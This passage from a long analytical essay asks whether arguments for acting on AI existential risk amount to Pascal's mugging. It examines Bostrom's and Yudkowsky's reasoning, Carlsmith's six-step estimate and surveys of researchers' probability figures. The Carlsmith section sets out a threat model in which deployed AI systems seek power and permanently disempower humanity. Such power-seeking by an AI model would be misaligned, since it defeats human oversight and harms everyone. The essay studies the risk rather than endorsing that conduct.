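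He also relies on enormous stakes to rank existential risk above every other cause. When he reviewed the talk, he called its figure of 7 billion lives "stupidly low" because the ranking depends on the value of future galaxies. A donor who cares only about people alive now might accept all his probabilities and still reject that ranking. But his argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, because he multiplies the huge value by a probability he considers substantial.

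His disavowal also applies to whole projects, not individual gifts. A reader asked whether it would be wrong to give MIRI $100 for the sake of slightly raising its chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each additional dollar changes the probability of success only slightly. He would call it Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. That is a reasonable way to think about a joint effort, but it doesn't settle how a single donor should compare the gift with one that would certainly help somebody.

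However, Yudkowsky is willing to ignore surprisingly high probabilities. In the comments on the Fermi post, he wrote that he was usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1 percent. He thought 10 percent was far too high to ignore in a major decision, but he would be uncomfortable building his life around even that. Buffon ignored only risks below 1 in 10,000, and by this measure Yudkowsky is less vulnerable to a Pascal's mugging than almost any of the philosophers who proposed cut-offs.

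Yudkowsky also said in *Pascal's Muggle* that the use of his term for any high-stakes appeal was enough to make him regret inventing it. His original puzzle needs payoffs on the scale of a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. He thought that even the 10¹⁸ happy days in Bostrom's version were too few to cause the problem, and he called 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms within range of our telescopes, a small large number.

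He can define the term as he likes, but his definition is too narrow. If a Pascal's mugging requires stakes of a googolplex or more, then no appeal to humanity's future in the known universe could ever be one, even if it rested on a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The critics had a simpler objection to acting on tiny probabilities, and Bostrom had published an argument that used 10⁻²⁰.

### What Bostrom's dialogue commits him to

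Bostrom's 2009 dialogue doesn't make clear what he thinks. It ends when Pascal pays, and Bostrom never says which of Pascal's assumptions, if any, is wrong. The title suggests that Pascal has been robbed, but a footnote credits the name to Yudkowsky. The dialogue doesn't mention AI or human extinction.

The dialogue supports the claim that a stranger with a big enough promise can get the money of anyone who shares Pascal's assumptions about value and risk. Most readers will take this as a reason to doubt one of those assumptions, or to doubt that people should maximize expected value. A few may conclude that Pascal was right to pay. Bostrom doesn't choose between these conclusions in the dialogue, so it isn't proof that he rejects arguments from tiny probabilities.

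Four years later he used similar assumptions himself, this time about future lives.

### A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point

The argument appears in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and almost word for word in his guide for general readers, *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013). The guide starts with a cautious estimate of how many future lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁶ future human lives. If civilization spreads through space and most minds run on computers, Bostrom puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

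He then supposes that this second figure has only a 1 percent chance of being correct, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That reduction is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰

and its expected value is

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom says that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives, which understates his own result of 10³⁰ lives by a factor of ten billion. The FAQ errs in the other direction, by a factor of 100. It gives ten billion lives as a millionth of a percentage point of 10¹⁶ lives, but the correct figure is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or a hundred million, as in the paper.

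Neither slip changes the conclusion, and that is a reason to be wary of the argument. Most decisions about how to spend money would change if the numbers behind them changed by a factor of ten billion, but this one doesn't. Bostrom could have made the reduction in risk ten billion times smaller and still had 10²⁰ lives to weigh against any ordinary charity, much as his mugger could always promise more days.

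The tiny number in this passage is the reduction in risk, not the risk itself. In the FAQ, Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century, from all causes, not only AI, are fairly typical among people who have examined the question. He adds that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the real figure might be much higher or lower. If the risk were 15 percent, the reduction would lower it to 14.999999999999999999 percent.

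Critics who object to acting on a negligible chance of making a difference have read the passage correctly, but it doesn't show that Bostrom thinks a catastrophe is wildly improbable. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of making a difference is 50,000 times smaller than the lowest of the proposed cut-offs, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reads the passage in this second way. He thinks it implies that we should give up chances to do enormous good now even if the probability of success were around 10⁻³⁰, "meaning, for all intents and purposes, no matter how small the probability". At 10⁻³⁰ the expected value would be 10²⁰ lives, which is also the figure in Bostrom's wording. Tarsney objects only to the idea that rationality requires us to act on such a small chance.

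It is less clear how firmly Bostrom endorsed the argument. The paper warns that this kind of reasoning has unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. In the FAQ, Bostrom writes that "one might argue" that even the tiniest reduction in risk beats any ordinary good, and he says the moral assumptions involved are widely but not universally accepted. Still, he concludes that people who want to help humanity in general should make reducing existential risk a leading priority, and he proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

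Nick Beckstead acknowledged the difficulty more directly in a summary of his dissertation. He wrote that his argument for shaping the far future requires us to be satisfied with a very small probability of averting a catastrophe, and that in extreme cases this can seem similar to Pascal's wager.

The measures Bostrom suggests would reduce risk by far more than the amount in his example. He says that more money for mapping large asteroids would probably reduce the asteroid risk by a modest fraction. Lewis put the chance of a "planet killer" at up to one in a million per century. At that upper limit, cutting the risk by a tenth would lower the total risk by 10⁻⁷, ten trillion times the 10⁻²⁰ in Bostrom's example. With the cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, that would be worth a billion lives in expectation. Bostrom thinks that asteroids are probably too small a risk to be the best target,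 but that mapping them might still do more good than conventional philanthropy. He could have made his case with numbers like these instead of 10⁻²⁰.

### The *New Yorker* version

The 2015 *New Yorker* profile brought the argument to many more people, and changed it. It summarized Bostrom as holding that "no matter how improbable extinction may be", its consequences are so bad that even the smallest step to prevent it is almost infinitely valuable. It then repeated the calculation with the billionth of a billionth, including the understated total. In the paper and the FAQ, the tiny number describes what an action achieves. The profile's summary applies the improbability to extinction itself, which makes Bostrom sound as though he would be just as worried if the danger were almost nonexistent. His arithmetic may commit him to that, but he didn't describe the actual risk that way.

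People argued about the profile in the discussion that followed Wiblin's complaint about the phrase "Pascal's mugging". One person had asked Bostrom about it and reported that he denied making the argument to the journalist in that way. Another replied that the journalist had taken the argument straight from Bostrom's paper, and that a couple of people had reported hearing Bostrom make a similar argument at an effective altruism conference.

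These accounts are compatible, because Bostrom could have written the passage and still said something different in the interview. His defenders in the discussion accepted that he had written it. One called the argument a fallback against anyone who thinks AI safety work will almost certainly fail, and guessed that Bostrom himself would give the field as a whole a better than 1 percent chance of success.

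Bostrom does not appear to have published a rejection of the argument in his own words. The denial is second-hand and concerns how he worded things to one journalist, so it can't be taken as disavowing what he published.

### Whether a disavowal helps

Yudkowsky thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and he tells others not to argue from tiny chances, so nobody should say that he wants action on AI because of a tiny chance of catastrophe. His statements don't show that he is right about the likelihood. One participant in the discussion with Karnofsky asked whether critics were really confused about what a Pascal's mugging is, or just thought that the probability of an existential catastrophe was low. A critic who thinks the probability is low can accept everything Yudkowsky says about how to reason. If the true chance of affecting the outcome is one in a billion, Yudkowsky should be working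 on something else by his own rule.

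## Does the charge assume what it needs to show?

Critics usually make the Pascal's mugging charge in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to tell which step an opponent should reject. Swoboda and colleagues faced the same problem with the arguments they collected from the media, and they rewrote each one as numbered premises with a conclusion, without claiming that any particular critic would accept every line. The Pascal's mugging charge, treated in the same way, comes out like this:

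1. An argument for action is a Pascal's mugging if it relies on enormous stakes to make up for a negligible probability.
2. We may dismiss a Pascal's mugging without looking into it further.
3. The argument for acting on AI risk relies on enormous stakes.
4. The probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster this century is negligible. **(In dispute)**
5. So the argument for acting on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging, and we may dismiss it.

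The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. A philosopher who accepts fanaticism would reject premise 2. Most people who worry about AI could accept the first three premises, and Yudkowsky more or less has, but they deny premise 4.

A critic could instead use the difference probability in premise 4, and the forum post *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that only this probability matters. But only the version above would let people dismiss the worry itself, whatever anyone proposes to do about it.

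### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it uses the point in dispute as a premise, so that only people who already agree have a reason to accept it. Suppose two friends find a mushroom and one thinks it is poisonous. The other says that edible mushrooms are safe to eat and this one is edible, so there is nothing to worry about. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the worried friend has no new reason to accept it, because they disagree about whether the mushroom is edible.

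*One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on how people turn each other's arguments around, compares logic to pipes, which can move water but can't create it. A valid argument passes on whatever support its premises have. Nothing in the charge supports premise 4, so someone who puts the catastrophe probability at 10 percent has no reason to change her mind. She would naturally ask "How do you know that?", one of the standard challenges to a premise described in *Understanding The Strategy Of Attacking Premises* (2006). Stories about wizards and muggers don't answer that question, because they resemble her case only if the probability she is worried about is as small as theirs.

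The charge doesn't beg the question against everyone, though. The conference attendees Matthews was answering had supplied the tiny probability themselves, so they disagreed with him about premise 2, and he could fairly use the wizard story to argue about that. The same story would beg the question against somebody who thinks that AI will probably kill us and that we have a decent chance of preventing it.

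### The reply that 10 percent isn't Pascalian

The usual answer to the charge is that the probabilities people actually give are much too high for a Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave this answer while criticizing a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is about one accident per 10 million flights.

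That principle sounds like the mugger's. Bostrom's mugger also thinks that larger stakes justify attention to smaller probabilities, and Price's slogan sets no lower limit on the probability. Price considers this objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a good answer if the probability is 10 percent, but a weaker one at Price's own benchmark of 1 in 10 million, which is below the 1 in a million that Lewis was prepared to defend.

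The writer Ozy Brennan (2026), in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, makes the same reply with more everyday examples. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave numbers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99. Nobody put the chance at one in a sextillion (10⁻²¹) and argued that the work was still worthwhile because septillions of people might live in the future.

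Brennan thinks we reason about probabilities like 10 percent all the time. Suppose a friend says that the local library gives out free ice cream one day a week, that she can't remember which day, and that it might be worth dropping by. The chance of ice cream is one in seven, and you wouldn't accuse her of Pascal's mugging. Brennan's own guess about extinction, if forced to pick a number, is about 1 percent, which isn't Pascalian either. By Brennan's reckoning, about 1 percent of people speak Korean natively, about 1 percent of Americans are incarcerated, and about 1 percent of people have red hair. The chance that at least two people in a random group of four share a birthday is 1.6 percent.

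The phrase "very small" is also ambiguous. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, a short summary of the debate, notes that some people call 1 percent "very small", which is right in ordinary speech. But a critic might get an opponent to agree that the risk is very small in this sense, and then apply a rule for ignoring very small probabilities that only makes sense at 10⁻¹⁶. This is equivocation rather than begging the question, and it is probably easier to do without noticing.

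Brennan's examples can't show that 10 percent, or 1 percent, is correct. Brennan acknowledges that safety workers' answers prove little, because people who conclude that AI will cause extinction tend to take jobs trying to stop it. So a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can complain that the reply "It isn't a mugging, because the probability is 10 percent" also begs the question, since it assumes a disputed probability just as the charge does.

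The critic has a point, but the reply doesn't have to prove as much as the charge does. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the writer Gary Drescher's distinction between countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, and invalidating it, which means showing that a step doesn't follow or a premise is false. Invalidating an argument removes it as a reason to believe the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. If a worried person only wants to know whether the charge should reassure her, she doesn't have to establish her 10 percent figure and can just point out that the critic has given her no reason to accept premise 4. She does need to defend her figure if she wants the critic to pay for AI safety research.

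### A dilemma for the critic

The charge of Pascal's mugging may seem either wrong or redundant. If the probability of catastrophe isn't negligible, premise 4 is false and the charge fails. If it is negligible, the critic must have some reason for thinking so, and that reason looks sufficient by itself to justify ignoring AI risk.

This dilemma works against a critic whose opponent is right that the risk is 10 percent. Its force is less clear if the true probability is something like 1 in 20,000, which Buffon would have ignored and Lewis would not. People could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether it is negligible, and they would then need to argue about Pascal's mugging itself.

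The dilemma also goes wrong at much lower probabilities. In the discussion below Lewis's post, one commenter worked through a case in which human-level AI has only a 10⁻¹² chance of arriving in the next 200 years. If it does arrive and nobody has worked out how to make it safe, humanity has less than an even chance of surviving, and extinction would cost 10²⁰ lives. Taking the chance of extinction as one half, the expected loss is

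10⁻¹² × ½ × 10²⁰ = 50 million lives.

A project that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 50,000 lives in expectation. Someone who maximizes expected value could therefore agree with the critic on every fact about AI, including how small the risk is, and still want to fund the project.

To win both, the critic needs premise 2 or another principle for when to stop multiplying. The choice matters because Borel's cut-off of one in a million rules out the project, and Tarsney's argument would permit ignoring it, but 10⁻¹² is well above the cut-off of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ that people attribute to Monton. The commenter instead rejected the project because, with human-level AI so remote, he doubted that anyone could tell whether safety work done now would make things better or worse.

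So the charge does add something, but only for people who give great weight to future generations. If we count just the eight billion people alive today, the expected loss in the commenter's case is four thousandths of a life, and nobody needs a theory of Pascal's mugging to decline to spend much on preventing that. Even people who count future lives can use the charge to decide what to do only once they think the probability is tiny, and the charge is not evidence that it is.

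### "Your argument would work at any probability"

A critic can avoid premise 4 by objecting that the opponent's argument would work at any probability, and so proves too much. The critic then doesn't have to claim that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, only that the opponent would have reached the same conclusion if it were, and that this is a sign of bad reasoning.

Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* describes a good test case. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the chemist Otto Rössler sued, arguing that the machine might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none declared it impossible. If a mere possibility of destroying humanity were enough to forbid an experiment, CERN should have left the machine off, and physicists wouldn't have used it to confirm the Higgs boson in 2012. So when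 Bengio appeals to the mere possibility of disaster, Doctorow can fairly ask for more than that.

One can check whether an argument is open to this complaint by lowering the probability until the recommendation changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy costs as much as saving 1,000 lives by other means, and that it would remove a hundredth of whatever risk AI poses. Counting only people alive today, the policy is worthwhile if the catastrophe probability is above

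1,000 / (0.01 × 8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 80,000.

If we count Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives instead, the policy is worthwhile at any risk above 10⁻⁴⁷. Someone who argues from present lives would have to give up the policy on learning that the risk was one in a million, but someone who argues from 10⁵² lives will never meet evidence strong enough to change their conclusion. The conditional complaint is properly aimed at the second argument.

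The complaint can defeat that person's argument but not the policy, which other arguments may support. It also can't show that multiplying stakes by probabilities is a mistake at 10 percent. The LessWrong post *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* notes that relativity improves on Newton's mechanics but still breaks down at singularities, and offers this as a reason not to trust our current theories of rational choice too far. But engineers still use relativity for satellites, and expected value could likewise be a good guide at 1 in 10 even if it is a poor one at 10⁻²⁰.

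Brennan agrees that the complaint holds if the odds are tiny, and calls people "very silly" if they would rest the case for shaping the future on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of doing so. Brennan then uses nearly the same words for people who cite this reasoning to dismiss all work on existential risk.

### Suspicion of enormous stakes

The same LessWrong post contains another objection that doesn't depend on premise 4. Its author thinks we should be careful about letting the scope of a conclusion outweigh its low probability. When a theory recommends something extraordinary and we can't get direct proof, he would discount the recommendation, even if he can't find anything wrong with the theory. In the comments he agrees that badly designed AI has at least a 20 percent chance of wiping us out, but he objects to what people go on to calculate from there. He finds it hard to accept, for instance,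 that the extinction of most other species hardly matters because humanity might one day colonize a distant supercluster of galaxies.

There are sensible reasons for this kind of suspicion. A commenter on Lewis's post suggested that people are bad at judging small probabilities that lack solid evidence, so con artists could exploit them with stories about huge payoffs, and that we may have learned to refuse such offers as a defense. (He had planned to study this hypothesis but gave up.)

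Another commenter described a pattern from high school debating. One speaker claims that a disaster is 1 percent likely. After an opponent argues for a minute, the probability looks more like 0.1 percent, and after another minute, 0.01 percent. The opponent has five more arguments of similar quality but no time to give them, and the first speaker says that even 0.01 percent is enough when the stakes are so high. The audience ought to consider how fast the estimate has fallen and guess where it would have ended up. It would be hard to call that inference circular, since the audience has watched the estimate shrink.

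Suspicion of this kind justifies a closer look and perhaps a lower estimate, but not dismissal. Lewis made a similar point to a commenter who thought a probability is Pascalian only if it is both extremely small and poorly supported by evidence. Lewis thought it reasonable to cut an estimate of AI risk by orders of magnitude if the subject seems outlandish, as long as one then takes the reduced estimate at face value. Cutting 10 percent by a factor of 1,000 gives 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times his threshold.

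The LessWrong post also proposes giving more weight to the consequences of being wrong than to those of being right. Price uses almost the same rule against people who dismiss AI risk. Courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and Price thinks that wrongly dismissing a danger to the whole species is worse than wrongly worrying about one. So he would put the heavier burden on those who say there is nothing to fear. Weighing the harm done by each kind of mistake doesn't favor the critic unless the precautions themselves would be disastrous.

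### Rejecting the premises because of the conclusion

Some critics may not want to argue about premises. They find it incredible that machines could end civilization, so they infer that any argument for that conclusion must be flawed. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who answered skeptics about the external world by holding up his hand. He was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise in the skeptics' arguments.

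The move is logically valid. From "A" and "if A, then B", we can infer B. But someone who is sure that B is false can use "if A, then B" to infer that A is false. Since both inferences are valid, the choice between them depends on whether we have better grounds for believing A or for disbelieving B.

*One Man's Modus Ponens* gives an example, from Thomas Nagel's account of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which the Moorean shift is clearly legitimate. You are accused of a crime on very convincing evidence, but you remember that you didn't do it. Your memory is evidence, even though the court can't inspect it, so you may reasonably conclude that the case against you contains a mistake. Plantinga thinks that a Christian's faith in the resurrection can withstand biological evidence in a similar way. He even suggests that people whose faith includes a literal biblical chronology can treat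 the evidence against it as misleading, but if that is allowed, anyone can use the Moorean shift to keep any belief.

Someone who uses this argument against AI risk needs something like Moore's hand or the defendant's memory, but nobody can observe that the AI of 2070 is harmless. The critic might have other grounds, such as a long record of failed predictions of doom, and these could be good enough. They would be reasons for a low probability, which the critic can state and other people can examine. If the critic has only a feeling that the conclusion is absurd, an opponent who doesn't share the feeling has no reason to be persuaded.

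Many people find a practical recommendation absurd, such as giving to AI safety instead of buying malaria nets. They may be right to reject it, but that wouldn't show that premise 4 is the mistake. The recommendation could instead be wrong because future lives count for less than its supporters think, because maximizing expected value is a bad rule, or because the donation wouldn't help.

In the comments on *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Yudkowsky said that if you disagree with a conclusion, you ought to be able to point to the premise or step you reject. Somebody replied that he probably couldn't find the flaw in most designs for a perpetual motion machine, but could still tell that they wouldn't work. That is a fair reply, although it depends on physics that everyone in the discussion accepts. Another reader took Yudkowsky to mean that failing to find the flaw should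 bother you, because it shows that you don't fully understand the subject. This seems about right as a standard for critics of AI risk. They may reject the conclusion first, but they should then look for the faulty step.

The post's author gave a different answer, that he could consider each premise probable and still reject the conclusion. He is right. Six premises that are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, are only 26 percent likely to all be true. But there is a limit to how much doubt a critic can justify this way, and we can work it out if the argument is detailed enough.

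### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) provides such an argument. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | A consideration on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain |
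| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialized systems might do the same jobs |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | Training strongly against power-seeking might go a long way |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would come first and prompt a response |
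| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent so, unlike in the debating example, further thought didn't lower the number.

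Suppose a critic thinks the answer should be one in a million. The six probabilities would then need a geometric mean of 10 percent, because 0.1⁶ is one in a million. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's own probabilities is 61 percent. For the answer to be 10⁻¹⁶, the probability Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's story, the geometric mean would have to be about 0.2 percent.

It is hard to see which steps a critic would rate so low. Doctorow would presumably choose step 1, because he doesn't think that current techniques will lead to intelligence. If he accepted Carlsmith's other numbers, he would have to put the chance of anyone building such AI by 2070 at about 1 in 80,000. That would be a very confident estimate, given the enormous sums he complains people are spending on AI.

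Mitchell's doubts apply to step 3, since she expects a superintelligent system to care about human values. To bring the overall risk down to one in a million through that step alone, she would need to give the step a probability of about 1 in 130,000. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits this part of the argument into two questions, whether capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with ours and whether the systems that do will seek power. A critic could doubt either one, but "very unlikely" in a newspaper interview needn't mean anything close to 1 in 130,000.

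Step 5 may be the most promising one for a critic to lower. Carlsmith himself thinks it far from certain that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of all human control. Governments might recall products, pass laws or sign treaties, and he points out that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that the world has largely avoided human cloning. If a critic lowers step 5 from 40 percent to 5 percent for these reasons, and also lowers step 3 to 10 percent, the total falls to about 0.16 percent, or 1 in 620. That is much lower than Carlsmith's estimate but still about 1,600 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

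Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also says that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI are much more worried about it than most people are. These are reasons to doubt his 5 percent estimate, but even his low estimate of about 1 percent is roughly 10,000 times higher than 10⁻⁶.

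The test of averaging the steps isn't fully neutral, because the result depends on how many steps there are. Carlsmith gives a shorter version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. A critic would need an average of 1 percent per step to bring this version down to one in a million. If the argument had twenty steps instead, an average of 50 percent would be enough, and that would look reasonable for each step. Yudkowsky calls this sort of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so the total falls with every step they add. The catastrophe might also happen by a route that skips some of the steps, so Carlsmith regards his product as a lower bound.

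A critic could fairly object to Carlsmith's whole scenario rather than to its individual steps. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, saying that the scenario seems like "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong. He tried to allow for that in his estimates, and a critic might allow for it much more. But to get from 5 percent to one in a million by general skepticism alone, she would have to give Carlsmith's way of estimating the risk only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being roughly right.

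## What probabilities have been given for an AI catastrophe?

Carlsmith's estimate is one person's, and Brennan's 1 percent is a guess. But several thousand AI researchers have also answered surveys about the danger, forecasters with good track records have debated it in a tournament, and some of the best-known people in the field have publicly given estimates. These range from almost zero to almost 100 percent, but nearly all are well above every cut-off that philosophers have seriously proposed for ignoring a probability.

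The probabilities people have given are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Some are for extinction. Others include "permanent disempowerment", in which people survive but lose control of their future for good, and a few are for a disaster that kills a million people. Only some give a deadline. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is far more alarming than a 10 percent chance of disempowerment at some point.

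### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the newest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents.

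In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Of those respondents, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

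Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the least worried quarter gave 1 percent or less. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", so outsiders have no expert consensus to defer to. That is fair if the aim is to estimate the risk, but people who say 1 percent and people who say 25 percent agree that the probability isn't Pascalian, since even 1 percent is 10,000 times Borel's one in a million. One of Hanania's readers commented that chances of 2 percent and 17 percent would call for very similar policies.

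Someone can give a high probability of catastrophe without being a campaigner. AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, and 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers write in their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. Someone can put extinction at 10 percent and worry more about something else without contradiction, but these results make one wonder how seriously some respondents take their own figures.

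The previous round, from October 2023, is now mainly useful for comparison. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the version of the question without a deadline, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

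The median doubled in little more than a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Opinion probably didn't change dramatically. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, and if the middle respondent is close to the border between the two, a small shift in opinion can double the median.

### Forecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but they aren't necessarily good at predicting the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were to discuss the risks in teams and compete for prize money, and combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was supposed to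 lead them to agree.

The median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260. The experts' median estimates were lower for earlier dates, at 1.1 percent by 2050 and 0.02 percent by 2030.

FRI now runs a continuing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In late spring 2026 FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, which is milder than extinction but would still mean more than 800 million deaths. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article treats FRI's polling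 as the best available evidence on whether AI will kill us all. Bloomberg's own answer was that nobody knows, and that the next best answer is "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high.

The probabilities also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Carlsmith puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina alone above $100 billion, so these figures are not evidence that experts expect extinction.

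### What prominent people have said

Individual estimates became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then wrote that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was not an official company estimate, and that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low.

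Even careful reporting can change the period an estimate covers. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly, but a summary at the top of the article gives the risk as more than 10 percent "this decade", which shortens the period to about four years.

In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Calling the number reasonable is a weaker claim than making a forecast of his own.

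Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

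Older statements tend to be vaguer about the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase has to mean extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord was more precise in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten.

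Some of the most worried people avoid percentages. Yudkowsky rejects them, but his book with Soares about superhuman AI is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the death of everyone on Earth is "the most likely outcome". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nobody would use such language for a one-in-a-billion chance.

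Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun are at the extremes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99.9 percent. Lists of p(doom) figures usually put LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, below 0.01 percent.

### Comparing the estimates with the cut-offs

The table compares each estimate with Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the highest that philosophers and mathematicians have seriously proposed. Any estimate above it also exceeds the other cut-offs.

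| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Below 0.01% | Less than 1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) | 38 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) | 300 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median) | 500 |
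| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% (median) | 1,000 |
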